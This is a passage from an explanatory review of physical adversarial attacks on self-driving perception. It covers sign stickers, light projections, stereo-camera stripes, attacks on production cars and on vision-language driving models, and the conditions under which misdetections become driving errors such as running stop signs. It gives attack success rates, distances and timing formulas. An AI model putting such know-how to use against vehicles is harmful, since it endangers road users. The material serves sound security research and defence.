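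Reviewers read the evidence differently. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) described the drive-by settings as practical. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) noted that several studies had found the altered signs "currently not dangerous to object detection models", which are more common in self-driving cars than classifiers. By then, both sides had evidence that a perturbation can survive a changing view if its designer plans for the changes and makes the perturbation large enough. Neither side had tested a carmaker's own system, though later researchers did.

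### Visible but easy to ignore

A pattern that a camera can register from across a junction is usually visible to a driver as well, so physical attackers mostly aim for changes that are inconspicuous, meaning that people see them but take no notice, rather than imperceptible. Eykholt and colleagues imitated graffiti for this reason, and later attacks imitate dirt, shadows, rust or advertising.

Some researchers assess stealth without testing it on people. *The Outline of Deception* places a narrow patch around the edge of a sign, away from the number or symbol that a driver looks at. It relies on computed similarity scores as evidence of stealth and leaves a study with human subjects for future work. On one scale, where 1 means identical, the altered signs scored 0.929. Signs with an ordinary square patch scored higher, at 0.959, although the paper describes such patches as conspicuous. These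 scores average over the whole image, so a small but glaring patch hardly lowers them.

The physical test of the edge patches was also small-scale. Researchers printed the altered signs on A4 paper and photographed them with a phone from 0.5 to 1.5 metres away. The patches fooled the network they were designed for in 78.3 per cent of cases, and three other networks in 43 to 52 per cent. The success rate fell with distance, even within this short range.

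In *Adversarial Wear and Tear*, Irshad, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained an image generator on photographs of damaged signs, then searched for damage that would make a classifier fail. They asked 32 people to rate images for realism on a scale from 1 to 5. Real signs averaged 4.17, the artificial damage 3.66, laser attacks 2.17 and shadow attacks 1.66. Participants had unlimited time, and just over half had a background in computer vision, so they may have been harder to fool than ordinary drivers, but they saw the images only on a screen. For the physical test, the researchers printed a 50 speed limit sign with the damage already in the picture, so they did not have to reproduce the cracks and peeling paint on a metal sign.

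An appearing attack differs in that people must not mistake the object for a real sign. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a text-to-image model to generate pictures that a detector reports as signs but that look like street art or logos. In the study, 121 people judged whether each picture contained a real stop sign and whether it was likely to appear in daily life.

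In the new pictures, 21 per cent of people saw a real stop sign, compared with 90 per cent for genuine ones. About the new pictures, 41 per cent thought they were likely to appear in daily life, compared with 12 to 18 per cent for three earlier kinds of attack. Pictures from an earlier method that included the word "STOP" looked natural to more people, at 63 per cent, but 68 per cent took them for real stop signs.

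A further test with 100 people suggests why such pictures can fool a detector. When Ma and colleagues removed the text from a generated stop sign, only 19 per cent of people recognised it, but the detector still reported a stop sign in 82 per cent of images. When they removed the characteristic shape instead, 35 per cent of people recognised the sign and the detector reported one in 62 per cent of images. People seem to rely heavily on the word, while the detector seems to rely more on shape and colour.

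Ma and colleagues also printed the pictures as posters and filmed them outdoors from up to 30 metres, with a camera like the one used in Baidu's Apollo driving system. The detector reported the false stop sign in 85.4 per cent of frames in sunshine, 74.7 per cent under cloud and 47.8 per cent at night. It reported a false speed limit sign in at least 96.6 per cent of frames in all three conditions. With one detector, an older attack that adjusts individual pixels worked only up to about 15 metres, while the generated picture worked up to 30. The researchers do not know why generated pictures remain so effective. Their attack also succeeded in separate tests on two production cars and in a driving simulator.

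None of these studies measured what people notice while driving. A driver has less time to examine a sign than a study participant looking at a screen. But a patch may have to stay in place for days, which would give regular passers-by and road crews many chances to report it.

### Light and lenses

An attack with light leaves nothing on the sign once the attacker switches it off. A projector can only add light, so its effect depends on how bright the scene already is. Ma and colleagues measured illumination of about 80 lux at night and 18,000 lux in sunshine. A projector that added 500 lux would make part of a sign about seven times as bright at night but less than 3 per cent brighter in the sun. A shadow attack, by contrast, needs strong light to block. Mirrors can redirect sunlight, but only while the sun is in a suitable position.

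Physical attacks are usually visible to people, but pulsed light is an exception. Flickering LEDs look steady to the eye, but they put stripes in a camera's image because some rows record the scene while the light is on and others while it is off.

*FIGhost* (2025) uses light to trigger a backdoor in a recognition network. The attacker marks a sign with fluorescent ink, which activates the backdoor when it glows under an ultraviolet lamp. The attack works only if someone has already corrupted the network's training, and it may fail when the lamp is more than 20 metres from the sign. The researchers drove on a closed road but evaluated only the network, not the whole vehicle.

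An attacker who can reach the car could alter the camera lens instead. *The Outline of Deception* mentions semi-transparent stickers on the camera as a known method. Unlike a sticker on a sign, a mark on the lens affects every image and stays at a fixed distance from the camera, though the objects behind it still change. The mark is too close to be in focus, so it appears as a soft blotch or haze, which limits how detailed the perturbation can be. A scratch would also scatter light across part of every frame.

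### Stripes that mislead stereo cameras

Some vehicles and robots measure distance with a stereo camera, which is a pair of cameras mounted side by side. A nearby object appears in noticeably different positions in the two images, while a distant one hardly shifts. The distance Z follows from the shift d, called the disparity:

Z = f · B / d

Here f is the focal length in pixels and B is the distance between the cameras. With f = 700 pixels and B = 0.12 metres, an object 7 metres away has a disparity of 12 pixels.

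To find the disparity, software compares a small area of the left image with areas at various positions in the right image, and chooses the best match. Repeating patterns make this ambiguous. If C(x, d) is the mismatch at pixel x for disparity d, and a pattern repeats every s pixels, then, as *DepthVanish* (2025) sets out,

C(x, d) ≈ C(x, d + n·s), for any whole number n

If stripes repeat every 4 pixels in the example, disparities of 8 and 16 match about as well as the correct 12. The software could therefore place the object at 10.5 or 5.25 metres instead of 7.

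Light can cause a similar mismatch. *DoubleStar* (2021) describes how strong beams, or the bright spots they create inside a lens, can make the software match two separate highlights as one object, so that a false obstacle appears close to the camera.

*Illusion of Depth* (Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues, September 2026) showed how far an attacker could exploit repeating patterns against stereo cameras. It traces the weakness to how these cameras sample a scene into pixels and how they are calibrated. The attacker needs only a simple pattern, with no gradient or surrogate model. The researchers tested two widely used matching algorithms, three neural networks that estimate depth, a model that combines stereo images with lidar, and two commercial cameras. On one of these cameras, the ZED2, an attacker could make an obstacle seem up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer. These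 figures are errors in the camera's distance estimate and do not show how a car would respond.

*Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (University of Florida, 2026) reports a test in which researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a real vehicle at a controlled site. The perception system estimated that part of the vehicle was closer than it was, and a half-second attack was enough to trigger emergency braking in a popular autonomous driving framework.

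Bhupathiraju and colleagues demonstrated the attack at speeds of up to 40 km/h only in CARLA, a driving simulator. The real-world test shows that a physical pattern can affect a driving system, but it used a framework at a test site, not a carmaker's finished product in traffic.

Repeating a pattern is not always enough to mislead a stereo camera. *DepthVanish* reports that a plain repeated patch produced an estimate of 7.1 metres when the true distance was 7 metres. The software may still match the two images correctly when the patch's edges or nearby objects help it identify the right repetition. The ZED2 results came from a different pattern and system, so those figures do not apply to every stereo camera.

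Sara Rampazzi, who led the Florida research, points out that the same error can occur without an attacker. The University of Florida gives the stripes of a fence as an example. Her team's proposed defence detects ambiguous matches and suppresses the false distances, instead of relying on more training images of stripes.

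## Whether attacks work on commercial cars the attacker cannot inspect

Few carmakers publish the neural networks in their cars, so an attacker usually has to compute a pattern on a surrogate model and rely on it also fooling the car's network. Researchers have tried this on production cars, with mixed results.

### Why a pattern computed on one model can fool another

Perturbations transfer partly because different networks learn some of the same faint patterns. A linear model gives a rough idea of how much two networks need to have in common. Suppose the surrogate and the target each multiply 150,528 pixel values by weights of equal size and add up the results. The attacker moves every pixel in the direction that lowers the surrogate's score. Where the target's weight has the same sign as the surrogate's, the target's score falls too, and where the signs differ, it rises. If the signs agree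 for a fraction q of the pixels, then

effect on the target = (2q − 1) × effect of a white-box attack on the target

If q is 0.5, the two models have nothing in common and the pattern has no more effect than random noise. If q is 0.6, the pattern keeps a fifth of its effect, which is still nearly 80 times the typical effect of random noise of the same size.

In the earlier example with an image of this size, moving every pixel by one brightness level lowered the score for "stop sign" by 5.9, enough to flip a label the network had given with 99 per cent confidence. With 60 per cent agreement, the same change lowers the score by only 1.2 and leaves the confidence at about 97 per cent, so the attacker has to move every pixel by four levels to flip the label. Real networks are not linear, but Szegedy and colleagues likewise found that perturbations transferred far more often when enlarged.

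Differences in training images, sign types and network design all reduce the agreement between the surrogate and the target. The camera and its image processing, which the attacker may not be able to copy, can also reduce it. Ma and colleagues add that attacks that adjust individual pixels tend to overfit, exploiting peculiarities of the surrogate that the target does not share. Even a pattern that fools the target's network may leave the car's display unchanged, because other software processes the detections first.

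### Early demonstrations on production cars

Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes tests on a Tesla Model S. The researchers had already broken into the car's driving computer through a flaw that Tesla has since fixed, so they could feed images to the network that detects rain and read its outputs. They still could not calculate gradients, and each test image took at least a second, too slow to estimate gradients or train a surrogate, so they used a search method that needs neither. With hardly any visible change to a stored image, they raised the network's score for rain from 0.0113 to 0.8204, and the wipers started.

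Tencent Keen Security Lab also tried to make a lane line disappear from the car's display, but this worked only with patches so conspicuous that a driver would probably notice them. The lab concluded that the lane recognition was robust, and suspected that Tesla had trained it on many broken and covered lines. Adding a false lane was easier. A few small stickers on the road at an intersection made the car's automatic steering follow a nonexistent lane into the one for oncoming traffic. Tesla replied that this was "not a real-world concern" because drivers can override the system at any time and should be ready to do so. The test showed that markings on a road can misdirect a real car, but it provides little evidence on whether attacks transfer to cars the attacker cannot inspect, because the researchers had access to the car's computer while they developed theirs.

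Researchers at McAfee, a computer security company, relied on transfer in a test published in 2020. They designed stickers to fool a sign classifier that they had built and connected to a webcam, then put such stickers on a 35 mph sign and showed it to two 2016 Teslas with Mobileye cameras. The cars read the sign as 85 mph. The researchers removed stickers one by one and found that a single small piece of black tape had the same effect. When the driver switched on a cruise control feature that adopts the detected speed limit, the car began to accelerate towards 85 mph, and the driver braked well before it reached that speed.

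The tape makes it doubtful that a delicate pattern transferred from the webcam classifier to the car's camera. The classifier ignored stickers in random places and failed only when several were in the right positions, while the camera misread the sign after a minor change to one digit. The camera may have been poor at reading altered digits, and an attacker could exploit that weakness without a surrogate model.

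The acceleration also required an early version of the feature and a double tap on a lever by the driver. In very limited tests, a newer Mobileye camera in a 2020 vehicle did not make the mistake. McAfee called its work "highly academic at this time". Tesla had stopped using Mobileye's cameras in 2016, according to CBS News' *Tesla tricked into speeding by researchers using electrical tape*, although many older cars still had them.

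In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) showed cars "phantoms", projected or displayed pictures of objects, without using a surrogate or a computed pattern. A Tesla Model X braked for a pedestrian projected onto the road, slowing from 18 to 14 mph. A Mobileye 630, a device that warns drivers but does not control the car, reported a wrong speed limit after the researchers projected a road sign. These projections worked at night, when they were visible, according to Ben-Gurion University's *Split-Second ‘Phantom’ Images Can Fool Tesla’s Autopilot*.

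In a later test, described in *Demo*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2021) hid a stop sign in half a second of a video advertisement. They played it on a 42-inch television in the middle of a campus road, and a Tesla on Autopilot stopped. The car's radar and ultrasonic sensors could not have detected a solid stop sign, so the car had relied on its camera. Nassi and colleagues suspect that this reflects a deliberate "better safe than sorry" policy. Like the signs that Peri and Wool inserted into a video stream, the picture was not strictly an adversarial example. The television stood in for a hacked billboard, but a real billboard would stand beside the road, not in the car's path.

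Wang, Xie and colleagues list another early case, from 2022. Jia and colleagues computed altered speed limit signs on a surrogate and tried them on one unnamed car model. The car failed to display the limit, but Jia and colleagues ran each test only once.

Each of these teams reported success on one or two car models. Their results show that production cars can fail, but not how often an attack would work on a car the attacker had not picked for its weakness.

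### Thirty combinations on four cars

Wang and colleagues tested attacks on four borrowed or rented cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years, all from the 15 best-selling brands in the United States. To protect the manufacturers, they list five possible models, from Tesla, Toyota, Nissan, Mazda and Hyundai, without revealing which four they tested. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limit signs and one recognised both, which makes five pairs of car and sign type.

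Wang and colleagues chose the three published hiding attacks that had already transferred between research models in the physical world. These were the later version of Eykholt and colleagues' sticker attack, designed for detectors, a 2019 attack by Zhao and colleagues, and one by Jia and colleagues. None of the three teams had released its code, so Wang's team rebuilt the attacks with advice from the original researchers. They computed each attack on two surrogates: YOLO v5, which finds and labels objects in a single pass, and Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions of the image and then labels them. Three attacks, two surrogates and five car-sign pairs make 30 combinations.

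The tests took place on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons. A driver started about 50 metres from the sign and approached at 5 mph (8 km/h), three times for each combination. An attack succeeded if the car's display did not show a stop sign before the car passed it, or did not show a new speed limit as the car passed the sign, which is when these cars normally display it. Maps could not have helped the cars, because the signs stood on the roof only for the test.

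The cars recognised every unaltered sign. Of the 30 combinations, 28 failed in all three runs and two succeeded in all three, for an overall success rate of 6.67 per cent. Both successes were against the stop sign function of the car that recognised both types of sign. One was Eykholt and colleagues' attack computed on Faster R-CNN, and the other was Zhao and colleagues' attack computed on YOLO v5. Neither attack worked on that car when the surrogates were swapped.

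The original papers had reported transfer rates of 18.9, 46.1 and 89.8 per cent, an average of 51.6. These rates predicted the results on real cars poorly. The attack with the highest reported rate, by Jia and colleagues, never worked on the cars, while the one with the lowest worked every time against one function of one car. The two averages also measure different things, because the papers counted how often an attack fooled a research model on single images, while Wang and colleagues counted success over whole approaches to a sign.

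The 6.67 per cent figure applies to an attacker who picks a pattern, a surrogate and a car without testing them first. It is too low for one who can rent the same model as the victim's car, try all six patterns and keep one that works. That attacker would have succeeded against one of the five pairs of car and sign.

### Cars that remember signs

A likely reason for the low success rate is that some cars memorise signs. To test for this, Wang and colleagues parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, and then hid the sign. After 20, 40 or 60 seconds, they drove the car past the place where the sign had been. Three of the four cars remembered the sign in every trial. They displayed the speed limit when they reached the empty spot, or kept displaying the stop sign until they had passed that spot.

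These cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed its position, which Wang and colleagues call spatial memorisation. An ordinary tracker typically deletes an object within about three seconds of last detecting it.

For a car with such a memory, one correct detection during the approach is enough to defeat a hiding attack. An appearing attack benefits instead, because one false detection is enough to put a sign on the display. Suppose the approach consists of m segments, each just long enough for the car to memorise a sign, and an attack has a chance x of working in each. If the segments are independent, then

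chance that a hiding attack succeeds = xᵐ

chance that an appearing attack succeeds = 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ

The second formula subtracts from 1 the chance that the attack fails in every segment. With x = 0.5 and m = 5, the hiding attack succeeds about 3 per cent of the time and the appearing attack about 97 per cent, although both fool the network equally often. Even with x = 0.1, the appearing attack succeeds 41 per cent of the time.

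In practice, success varies with distance. Wang and colleagues therefore divide the approach into n distance ranges, measure the share of images f on which the hiding attack works in each range, and calculate

chance of hiding = (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₙ)^(m/n), with m = d / (v·t)

Here d is the distance from which the car can normally detect the sign, v is the car's speed, and t is the shortest time in which the car can memorise a sign. The exponent adjusts for the difference between the number of distance ranges and the number of memory segments. The researchers knew only that t is at most one second, so they averaged the results over values of t from 0.05 to 1 second. They also averaged over speeds from 25 to 35 mph.

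The researchers printed the attacks on stop signs and filmed them outdoors from up to 30 metres. The table compares the average success on single images with the estimated success against a system that memorises signs. The transfer figures are averages over six research models.

| Hiding attack | White-box, single images | White-box, with memory | Transfer, single images | Transfer, with memory |
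|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| Jia and colleagues | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

Poor performance at one range of distances can make a hiding attack fail. In the white-box test, the attack of Eykholt and colleagues worked on every image taken from more than 25 metres away, but on only 10 per cent of those taken from 5 to 10 metres away. The attack of Zhao and colleagues had a success rate of at least 56.6 per cent at every distance, so it kept about half of its average success.

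The estimates depend heavily on the memorisation time, which is unknown. At 30 mph, the formula gives the attack of Eykholt and colleagues a chance of about 15 per cent if the car needs a full second to memorise a sign, and about 2 per cent if it needs half a second. Multiplying the rates also assumes that the segments are independent, but one pattern may work in all of them, as it may across the video frames in a majority vote. If the results were perfectly correlated, an attack with x = 0.5 would succeed half the time regardless of the number of segments.

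Memory also does not explain which cars resisted the attacks. The one car without it recognised only stop signs and withstood all six patterns, while both successful attacks were on a car that had it. Wang and colleagues describe memory as one potential major factor. The reasons for the other results remain unknown, though the researchers speculate that the vulnerable car's maker may have tuned its stop sign function to avoid false alarms, or that new network designs take a long time to reach production.

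### What the low success rate leaves open

The results do not show that commercial cars are safe from such attacks, because three runs per combination are too few to rule out an attack that works some of the time. An attack that succeeds in 40 per cent of approaches would still fail three times in a row about 22 per cent of the time. However, most of the 28 failed combinations are very unlikely to have had such a success rate, because all 84 of their runs failed. Wang and colleagues explain that the three runs for every sign already took over two hours per car, and that the light would have changed too much during a much longer test.

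The low speed probably helped the cars resist the attacks. At 5 mph, a car takes about 13 seconds to cover the last 30 metres before a sign, compared with just over 2 seconds at 30 mph. If the car needs one second to memorise a sign and a hiding attack works in 90 per cent of segments, the formula gives the attack a 24 per cent chance of success at 5 mph and 79 per cent at 30 mph. Motion blur at higher speeds could weaken the pattern, but it could also make the sign harder to detect.

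The four cars may not be typical either. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2 per cent of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. But they counted all sales of the five possible brands, one of which they did not test, and treated every model from a brand as if it behaved like the one tested.

Two of the three attacks also date from 2019 or earlier, and none of the designers knew about spatial memorisation. An attacker who knew about it could concentrate on the distances where a pattern is weakest. The tests left out an attack that some of the same researchers designed in 2023 for a whole driving system, because nobody had shown that it transferred.

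The most important gap is that Wang and colleagues tried only hiding attacks on the cars. Zhao and colleagues also designed an appearing attack, which in the white-box test succeeded on single images only about a third as often as their hiding attack. With memory included, however, its estimated success rate was 87.6 per cent, against 45.1 for the hiding attack. When the attacks were transferred to other models, the figures were 64.2 and 12.4 per cent. With memory, refining such attacks also adds little. One design feature raised an appearing attack's success on single images by 22 percentage points, but raised its estimated success with memory only from 98.2 to 100 per cent.

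Ma and colleagues later tested appearing attacks on two production cars from leading brands, using generated pictures that resemble street art or logos. On a sunny afternoon, they drove each car past the pictures ten times per scenario, with the picture placed either ahead or off to one side, while an observer in the back seat checked the display. After each run, they moved the car away and made sure that it had cleared the sign from its memory. The cars displayed a 5 km/h speed limit or a "children crossing" sign in 97 per cent of all runs.

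This is a much higher success rate than Wang and colleagues found, and it fits their prediction that appearing attacks are easier. But the two studies also used different cars, signs and attack methods, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of memory. Ma and colleagues tested only two cars and two types of sign, and they recorded what the cars displayed, not whether they slowed down.

### Transfer between vision-language driving models

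The sign recognition systems in these tests have a narrow task. Some newer driving systems use vision-language models, which often start from large image networks that anyone can download. If several carmakers built on the same public network, an attacker could use that network as a surrogate for part of each system.

Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, tested whether attacks transfer between three open driving models, Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD. In the CARLA simulator, they placed patches on a bus shelter near a crosswalk and on a billboard beside a highway. The crosswalk patch was meant to make the model recommend driving on while a pedestrian crossed, and the highway patch was meant to make it recommend turning right, towards a concrete barrier.

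The researchers computed a patch for each model without using its gradients, by submitting about 6,000 queries and adjusting the patch towards the variations that worked best. They then tested each patch on all three models, with five runs per pairing. The table gives the success rates at the crosswalk.

| Patch designed for | Tested on Dolphins | Tested on OmniDrive | Tested on LeapVAD |
|---|---|---|---|
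| Dolphins | 76.0% | 58.3% | 62.1% |
| OmniDrive | 61.7% | 84.4% | 68.5% |
| LeapVAD | 65.2% | 72.1% | 71.7% |

The patches lost surprisingly little effectiveness when transferred to models they were not designed for. The LeapVAD patch worked slightly better on OmniDrive than on LeapVAD. On the highway, transferred patches succeeded 61.7 to 74.3 per cent of the time. A single patch optimised on all three models succeeded 63.5 to 69.8 per cent of the time, but its designers could query all three.

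Fernandez and colleagues attribute most of the vulnerability to the vision encoder, the part of the model that turns an image into numbers for the language part. They argue that patches transfer best between Dolphins and LeapVAD because these two models have similar encoders. The success rates do not support this well, since at the crosswalk patches transferred more often between LeapVAD and OmniDrive (68.5 and 72.1 per cent) than between Dolphins and LeapVAD (62.1 and 65.2 per cent). All three models may have learned similar patterns from similar images, whatever their encoders.

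These rates count every time a model recommended the unsafe action, including any times it would have done so without a patch. The patches were also simulated, so they were not tested with printing, real lighting or a real camera. Fernandez and colleagues did not test a production car, and for the sign attacks, success against research models was a poor predictor of success against production cars.

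## Whether a perception error becomes a driving error

Most of the tests on commercial cars recorded what the car displayed, which does not show how it would have driven. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues distinguish model-level failures, in which the network alone makes an error such as a wrong label, from system-level failures, in which the vehicle violates its functional or safety requirements, for example by running a stop sign. The rest of the driving software can cancel out the network's error or make it worse before the car acts on it.

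### How errors die out or grow

A tracker ignores brief errors because it waits for several detections before it accepts an object and for several misses before it drops one. Baidu's Apollo driving system creates a track after four detections in a row and deletes it after six misses in a row, according to the 2023 study by Wang and colleagues. A tracker from a research paper waits for 40 misses, and some commercial cars keep a sign in memory until they have passed it. The delay in dropping objects can also prolong an attack, because once a false sign has appeared in four successive frames, Apollo's tracker keeps it for several frames after it vanishes.

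Planners also leave a margin for harder braking. Suppose a car travelling at 35 mph (56 km/h) normally slows at 3.4 m/s² but can brake at 6 m/s². It needs 36 metres to stop at the normal rate and 20 metres at the higher one, so if it detects the sign late, it can start braking up to about one second later than normal and still stop in time.

Predicting other vehicles' paths can make a perception error larger. If the detector places a parked car slightly closer to the lane in each frame, the tracker calculates a sideways speed for it. The prediction software then extends this movement into the future, and the planner may brake for a car that has not moved.

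In a closed loop, the car's movement changes the next image, which can correct an error. When a car drifts left, its lane appears further to the right in the image, and the network steers back. The loop can also compound an error. A network trained on recordings of good driving has had few examples from a car halfway out of its lane, so it may steer worse there and let the car drift further.

### How long a detector has to miss a stop sign

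A car runs a stop sign if it reaches the last point at which it could stop and its tracker has not accepted the sign. At speed v and deceleration a, that point is a distance d before the line:

d = v² / 2a

If the detector normally recognises the sign from a distance D, a hiding attack has to keep the tracker from accepting it for a time

t = (D − d) / v

The table assumes that D is 40 metres and that the camera takes 20 frames per second.

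| Speed | Hard braking: distance | Hard braking: time to hide the sign | Gentle braking: distance | Gentle braking: time to hide the sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 10 m | 2.6 s (53 frames) | 18 m | 1.9 s (39 frames) |
| 30 mph | 15 m | 1.9 s (37 frames) | 26 m | 1.0 s (20 frames) |
| 35 mph | 20 m | 1.3 s (25 frames) | 36 m | 0.3 s (5 frames) |

The attack can fail in some frames, but with Apollo's settings it must keep the detector from finding the sign in four consecutive frames. If the detector still found the sign in half of the frames, at random, the tracker would fail to accept the sign in about 43 per cent of approaches at 35 mph and 15 per cent at 25 mph, assuming hard braking.

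If the tracker has already accepted the sign, six missed frames, or 0.3 seconds, are enough to delete it, but they have to come at the right moment. At 35 mph the car covers 4.7 metres in that time, so the detector would have to miss the sign from 25 metres to 20, for instance. With the tracker that deletes a sign only after 40 misses, the failure has to last two seconds and begin more than 50 metres from the line.

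A late detection still reduces the harm. A car that starts to brake hard 10 metres before the line crosses it at about 25 mph instead of 35.

### High misdetection rates without a missed stop

Wang and colleagues tested whether published hiding attacks last long enough to cause a driving error. They printed full-size altered stop signs, filmed them from a road at distances of 45 to 4 metres, and measured how often four detectors found the sign in each of nine distance ranges. They then ran a car in SVL, a driving simulator, and randomly deleted the sign from the detector's output to match the measured detection rates. The simulated car used a standard tracker, Apollo's planner and a speed controller from OpenPilot. The attacks' designers had worked with full access to detectors of the same types.

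Across the five combinations of attack and detector, the attacks hid the stop sign in 5.2 to 71.2 per cent of frames, averaged over the distance ranges. Yet at 25 to 35 mph, with ten runs each, the car never ran an altered stop sign in any setting where it reliably stopped for an unaltered one.

The average success rate of 71.2 per cent for the sticker attack by Eykholt and colleagues against YOLO v2 overstates the stickers' effect. YOLO v2 is an old detector that never found even the unaltered sign from more than 20 metres away, and the average counts all of those distances as successes for the attack. Between 10 and 20 metres, the detector found the altered sign slightly more often than the unaltered one. The stickers helped the attacker only within the last 10 metres, where even a car travelling at 25 mph can no longer stop in time.

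The attack by Zhao and colleagues against YOLO v3 hid the sign at longer range, but rarely just before the car had to brake. At 30 mph, the car has to start braking about 15 metres from the line. Between 15 and 20 metres, the detector still found the altered sign in 90.4 per cent of frames. If misses are independent from frame to frame, the chance that it misses the sign in six given consecutive frames is less than one in a million.

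As with majority votes over video frames, misses in real driving are probably not independent from frame to frame. The simulator set the result for each frame separately, so it may have produced fewer long runs of misses than a real drive would.

### Designing the attack for the whole car

Wang and colleagues traced the failures to the distances for which designers had optimised their patterns. When averaging over simulated views, earlier designers had sampled all apparent sizes of the sign equally. A moving car does not see all sizes equally often. A sign of width L at distance D appears s = f·L/D pixels wide, where f is the focal length in pixels. At constant speed v and η frames per second, the number of frames for each pixel of apparent width is

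η · f · L / (v · s²)

The camera records four times as many frames per pixel of width for a sign that appears 30 pixels wide as for one that appears 60 pixels wide.

Their redesign, SysAdv, weights each size by 1/s². It also leaves out distances at which the car can no longer stop or the detector would not see the sign anyway. The table shows how often the simulated car then ran the sign. With the original attacks, it never did so in any case listed. A dash marks speeds that the researchers left out because the car sometimes ran unaltered signs too.

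| Redesigned attack and detector | 25 mph | 30 mph | 35 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues' attack, YOLO v2 | 100% | – | – |
| Jia and colleagues' attack, YOLO v3 | 40% | 100% | – |
| Jia and colleagues' attack, YOLO v5 | 10% | 80% | 100% |

The average is about 70 per cent. The new weighting alone achieved about 20 per cent, and the narrower range of distances alone achieved 28 per cent. Faster cars were more vulnerable because they have to decide while the sign is still small, and a small sign is easier to hide. At 25 mph, the decision comes about 10 metres from the line. The redesigned pattern hid the sign from YOLO v5 in only 4 per cent of frames between 10 and 15 metres, and even the 10 per cent in the table required an extra adjustment.

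When the researchers varied the tracker and the braking at 35 mph, violations occurred in 18 per cent of runs with the original attack on YOLO v5 and 98 per cent with the redesigned one. All of the original attack's violations occurred with gentle braking, which has to start 36 metres from the line. At that distance, YOLO v5 detected even the unaltered sign in only about a quarter of frames. The comparison includes no runs with unaltered signs, so some of these violations may have come from the detector's ordinary failures.

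Pedestrians were easier to hide than signs. When the researchers digitally added an existing T-shirt pattern to real video, the simulated car hit the pedestrian in 47 per cent of runs. With a redesigned pattern, it did so in 82 per cent. The existing pattern hid the pedestrian from YOLO v2 in 86 per cent of frames at distances between 15 and 20 metres. So the finding that published attacks do not affect driving, which holds for stop signs under particular settings, does not extend to hiding attacks in general.

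### Errors in position and path

An attacker can affect the steering more directly through lane centring, because the attack does not depend on the system accepting or deleting an object. Nguyen and colleagues report that dirt-like road patches, designed by Sato and colleagues in 2021, can make a car leave its lane within a driver's reaction time. *Beyond Crash* describes the effect as a sustained sideways error that led to safety violations in the physical world.

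A rough calculation shows how a small steering error can take a car out of its lane. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a lane 3.6 metres wide has 0.9 metres to spare on each side. Suppose the road is straight, but the system steers the car at 72 km/h along a curve with a radius of 500 metres. The sideways acceleration is a gentle 0.8 m/s², yet the car reaches the lane marking in 1.5 seconds. A hiding attack at 35 mph needs a similar time, but it works only if the network misses the object almost completely, whereas the lane attack needs only a slight bias in one direction.

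In *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2026) designed a fixed camouflage for a car's body that looks different as the victim's viewing angle changes. In each successive frame, the victim's detector places the car a little closer to the victim's path, so the car seems to be cutting in. The researchers assume the attacker has white-box access to the detector but no knowledge of the later modules, although they used a planner to choose which way to push the car's estimated position.

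In one study, researchers rendered adversarial camouflage onto vehicles in nuScenes, a dataset of recorded drives, and ran three frames from each scene through two sets of tracking, prediction and planning software. On average, the estimated position moved by 0.12 metres in the first frame, 0.29 in the second and 0.52 in the third. The predicted path was then wrong by about 3 metres, more than five times the position error in the third frame. The planner braked hard, at 3 m/s² or more, in 55 per cent of cases with one set of software and 62 per cent with the other.

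The highest braking rate, 87.5 per cent, comes from eight scenes that the researchers had also used to optimise the camouflage. The main results give no braking rate for the same vehicles in ordinary paint. The closest comparison is a camouflage optimised without the term that shifts the estimated position, which still caused hard braking in 16 and 23 per cent of cases. The attack barely transferred between detectors, as a camouflage designed for one moved another's position estimate by at most 0.13 metres. Because the drives were recordings, the victim car's braking could not change the camera images that followed.

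### Patterns that move with the car

A pattern that travels with the car can stay in the camera's view longer than one fixed beside the road. In *Dynamic Deception*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) put an appearing attack on pedestrians' T-shirts in the CARLA simulator. The shirts showed a red camellia flower, altered so that a detector would report a stop sign. They computed the pattern using YOLO v5 as a surrogate and tested it on SimLingo, a vision-language-action model. They counted an attack as successful only if the car stopped completely while the model was reporting a stop sign.

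A single pedestrian never stopped the car. Two pedestrians, each wearing half of the picture, stopped it in five of ten runs when they walked at the car's speed and in none of ten when they stood still. A difference this large would arise by chance about 3 per cent of the time. The standing pedestrians produced slightly more false stop sign reports per run than the moving ones (25.8 against 22.3), so the number of reports does not explain the difference. The researchers suggest that the moving pattern slowed the car steadily before it reached the junction, which made a full stop more likely.

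The evidence that the adversarial pattern mattered is much weaker. Moving pedestrians stopped the car in three of ten runs when their shirts had an unaltered flower, and in one when they wore ordinary shirts. Ten runs are too few to distinguish the adversarial pattern's five successes from the unaltered flower's three. The model also detected stop signs at the junction when no pedestrians were present. The junction normally has a stop sign, which the researchers had removed.

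The attacker in *Beyond Crash* keeps the pattern in view for a whole journey by driving about 12 metres ahead of the victim. The screen on the attacker's car can show patterns for five steering directions, from sharp left to sharp right. A rear camera tracks the victim's response, and software switches to a stronger or weaker pattern if the victim strays from the attacker's route.

The researchers tested the grey-box version in CARLA on SimLingo and on TCP, a smaller end-to-end model. They counted an attack as successful if the victim came within 6 metres of the attacker's chosen destination. The attack succeeded on 34 of 39 routes against each model, but on routes with three junctions this fell to 10 of 13. The steering moved in the intended direction after only about three quarters of pattern changes, so the feedback from the rear camera probably matters a great deal.

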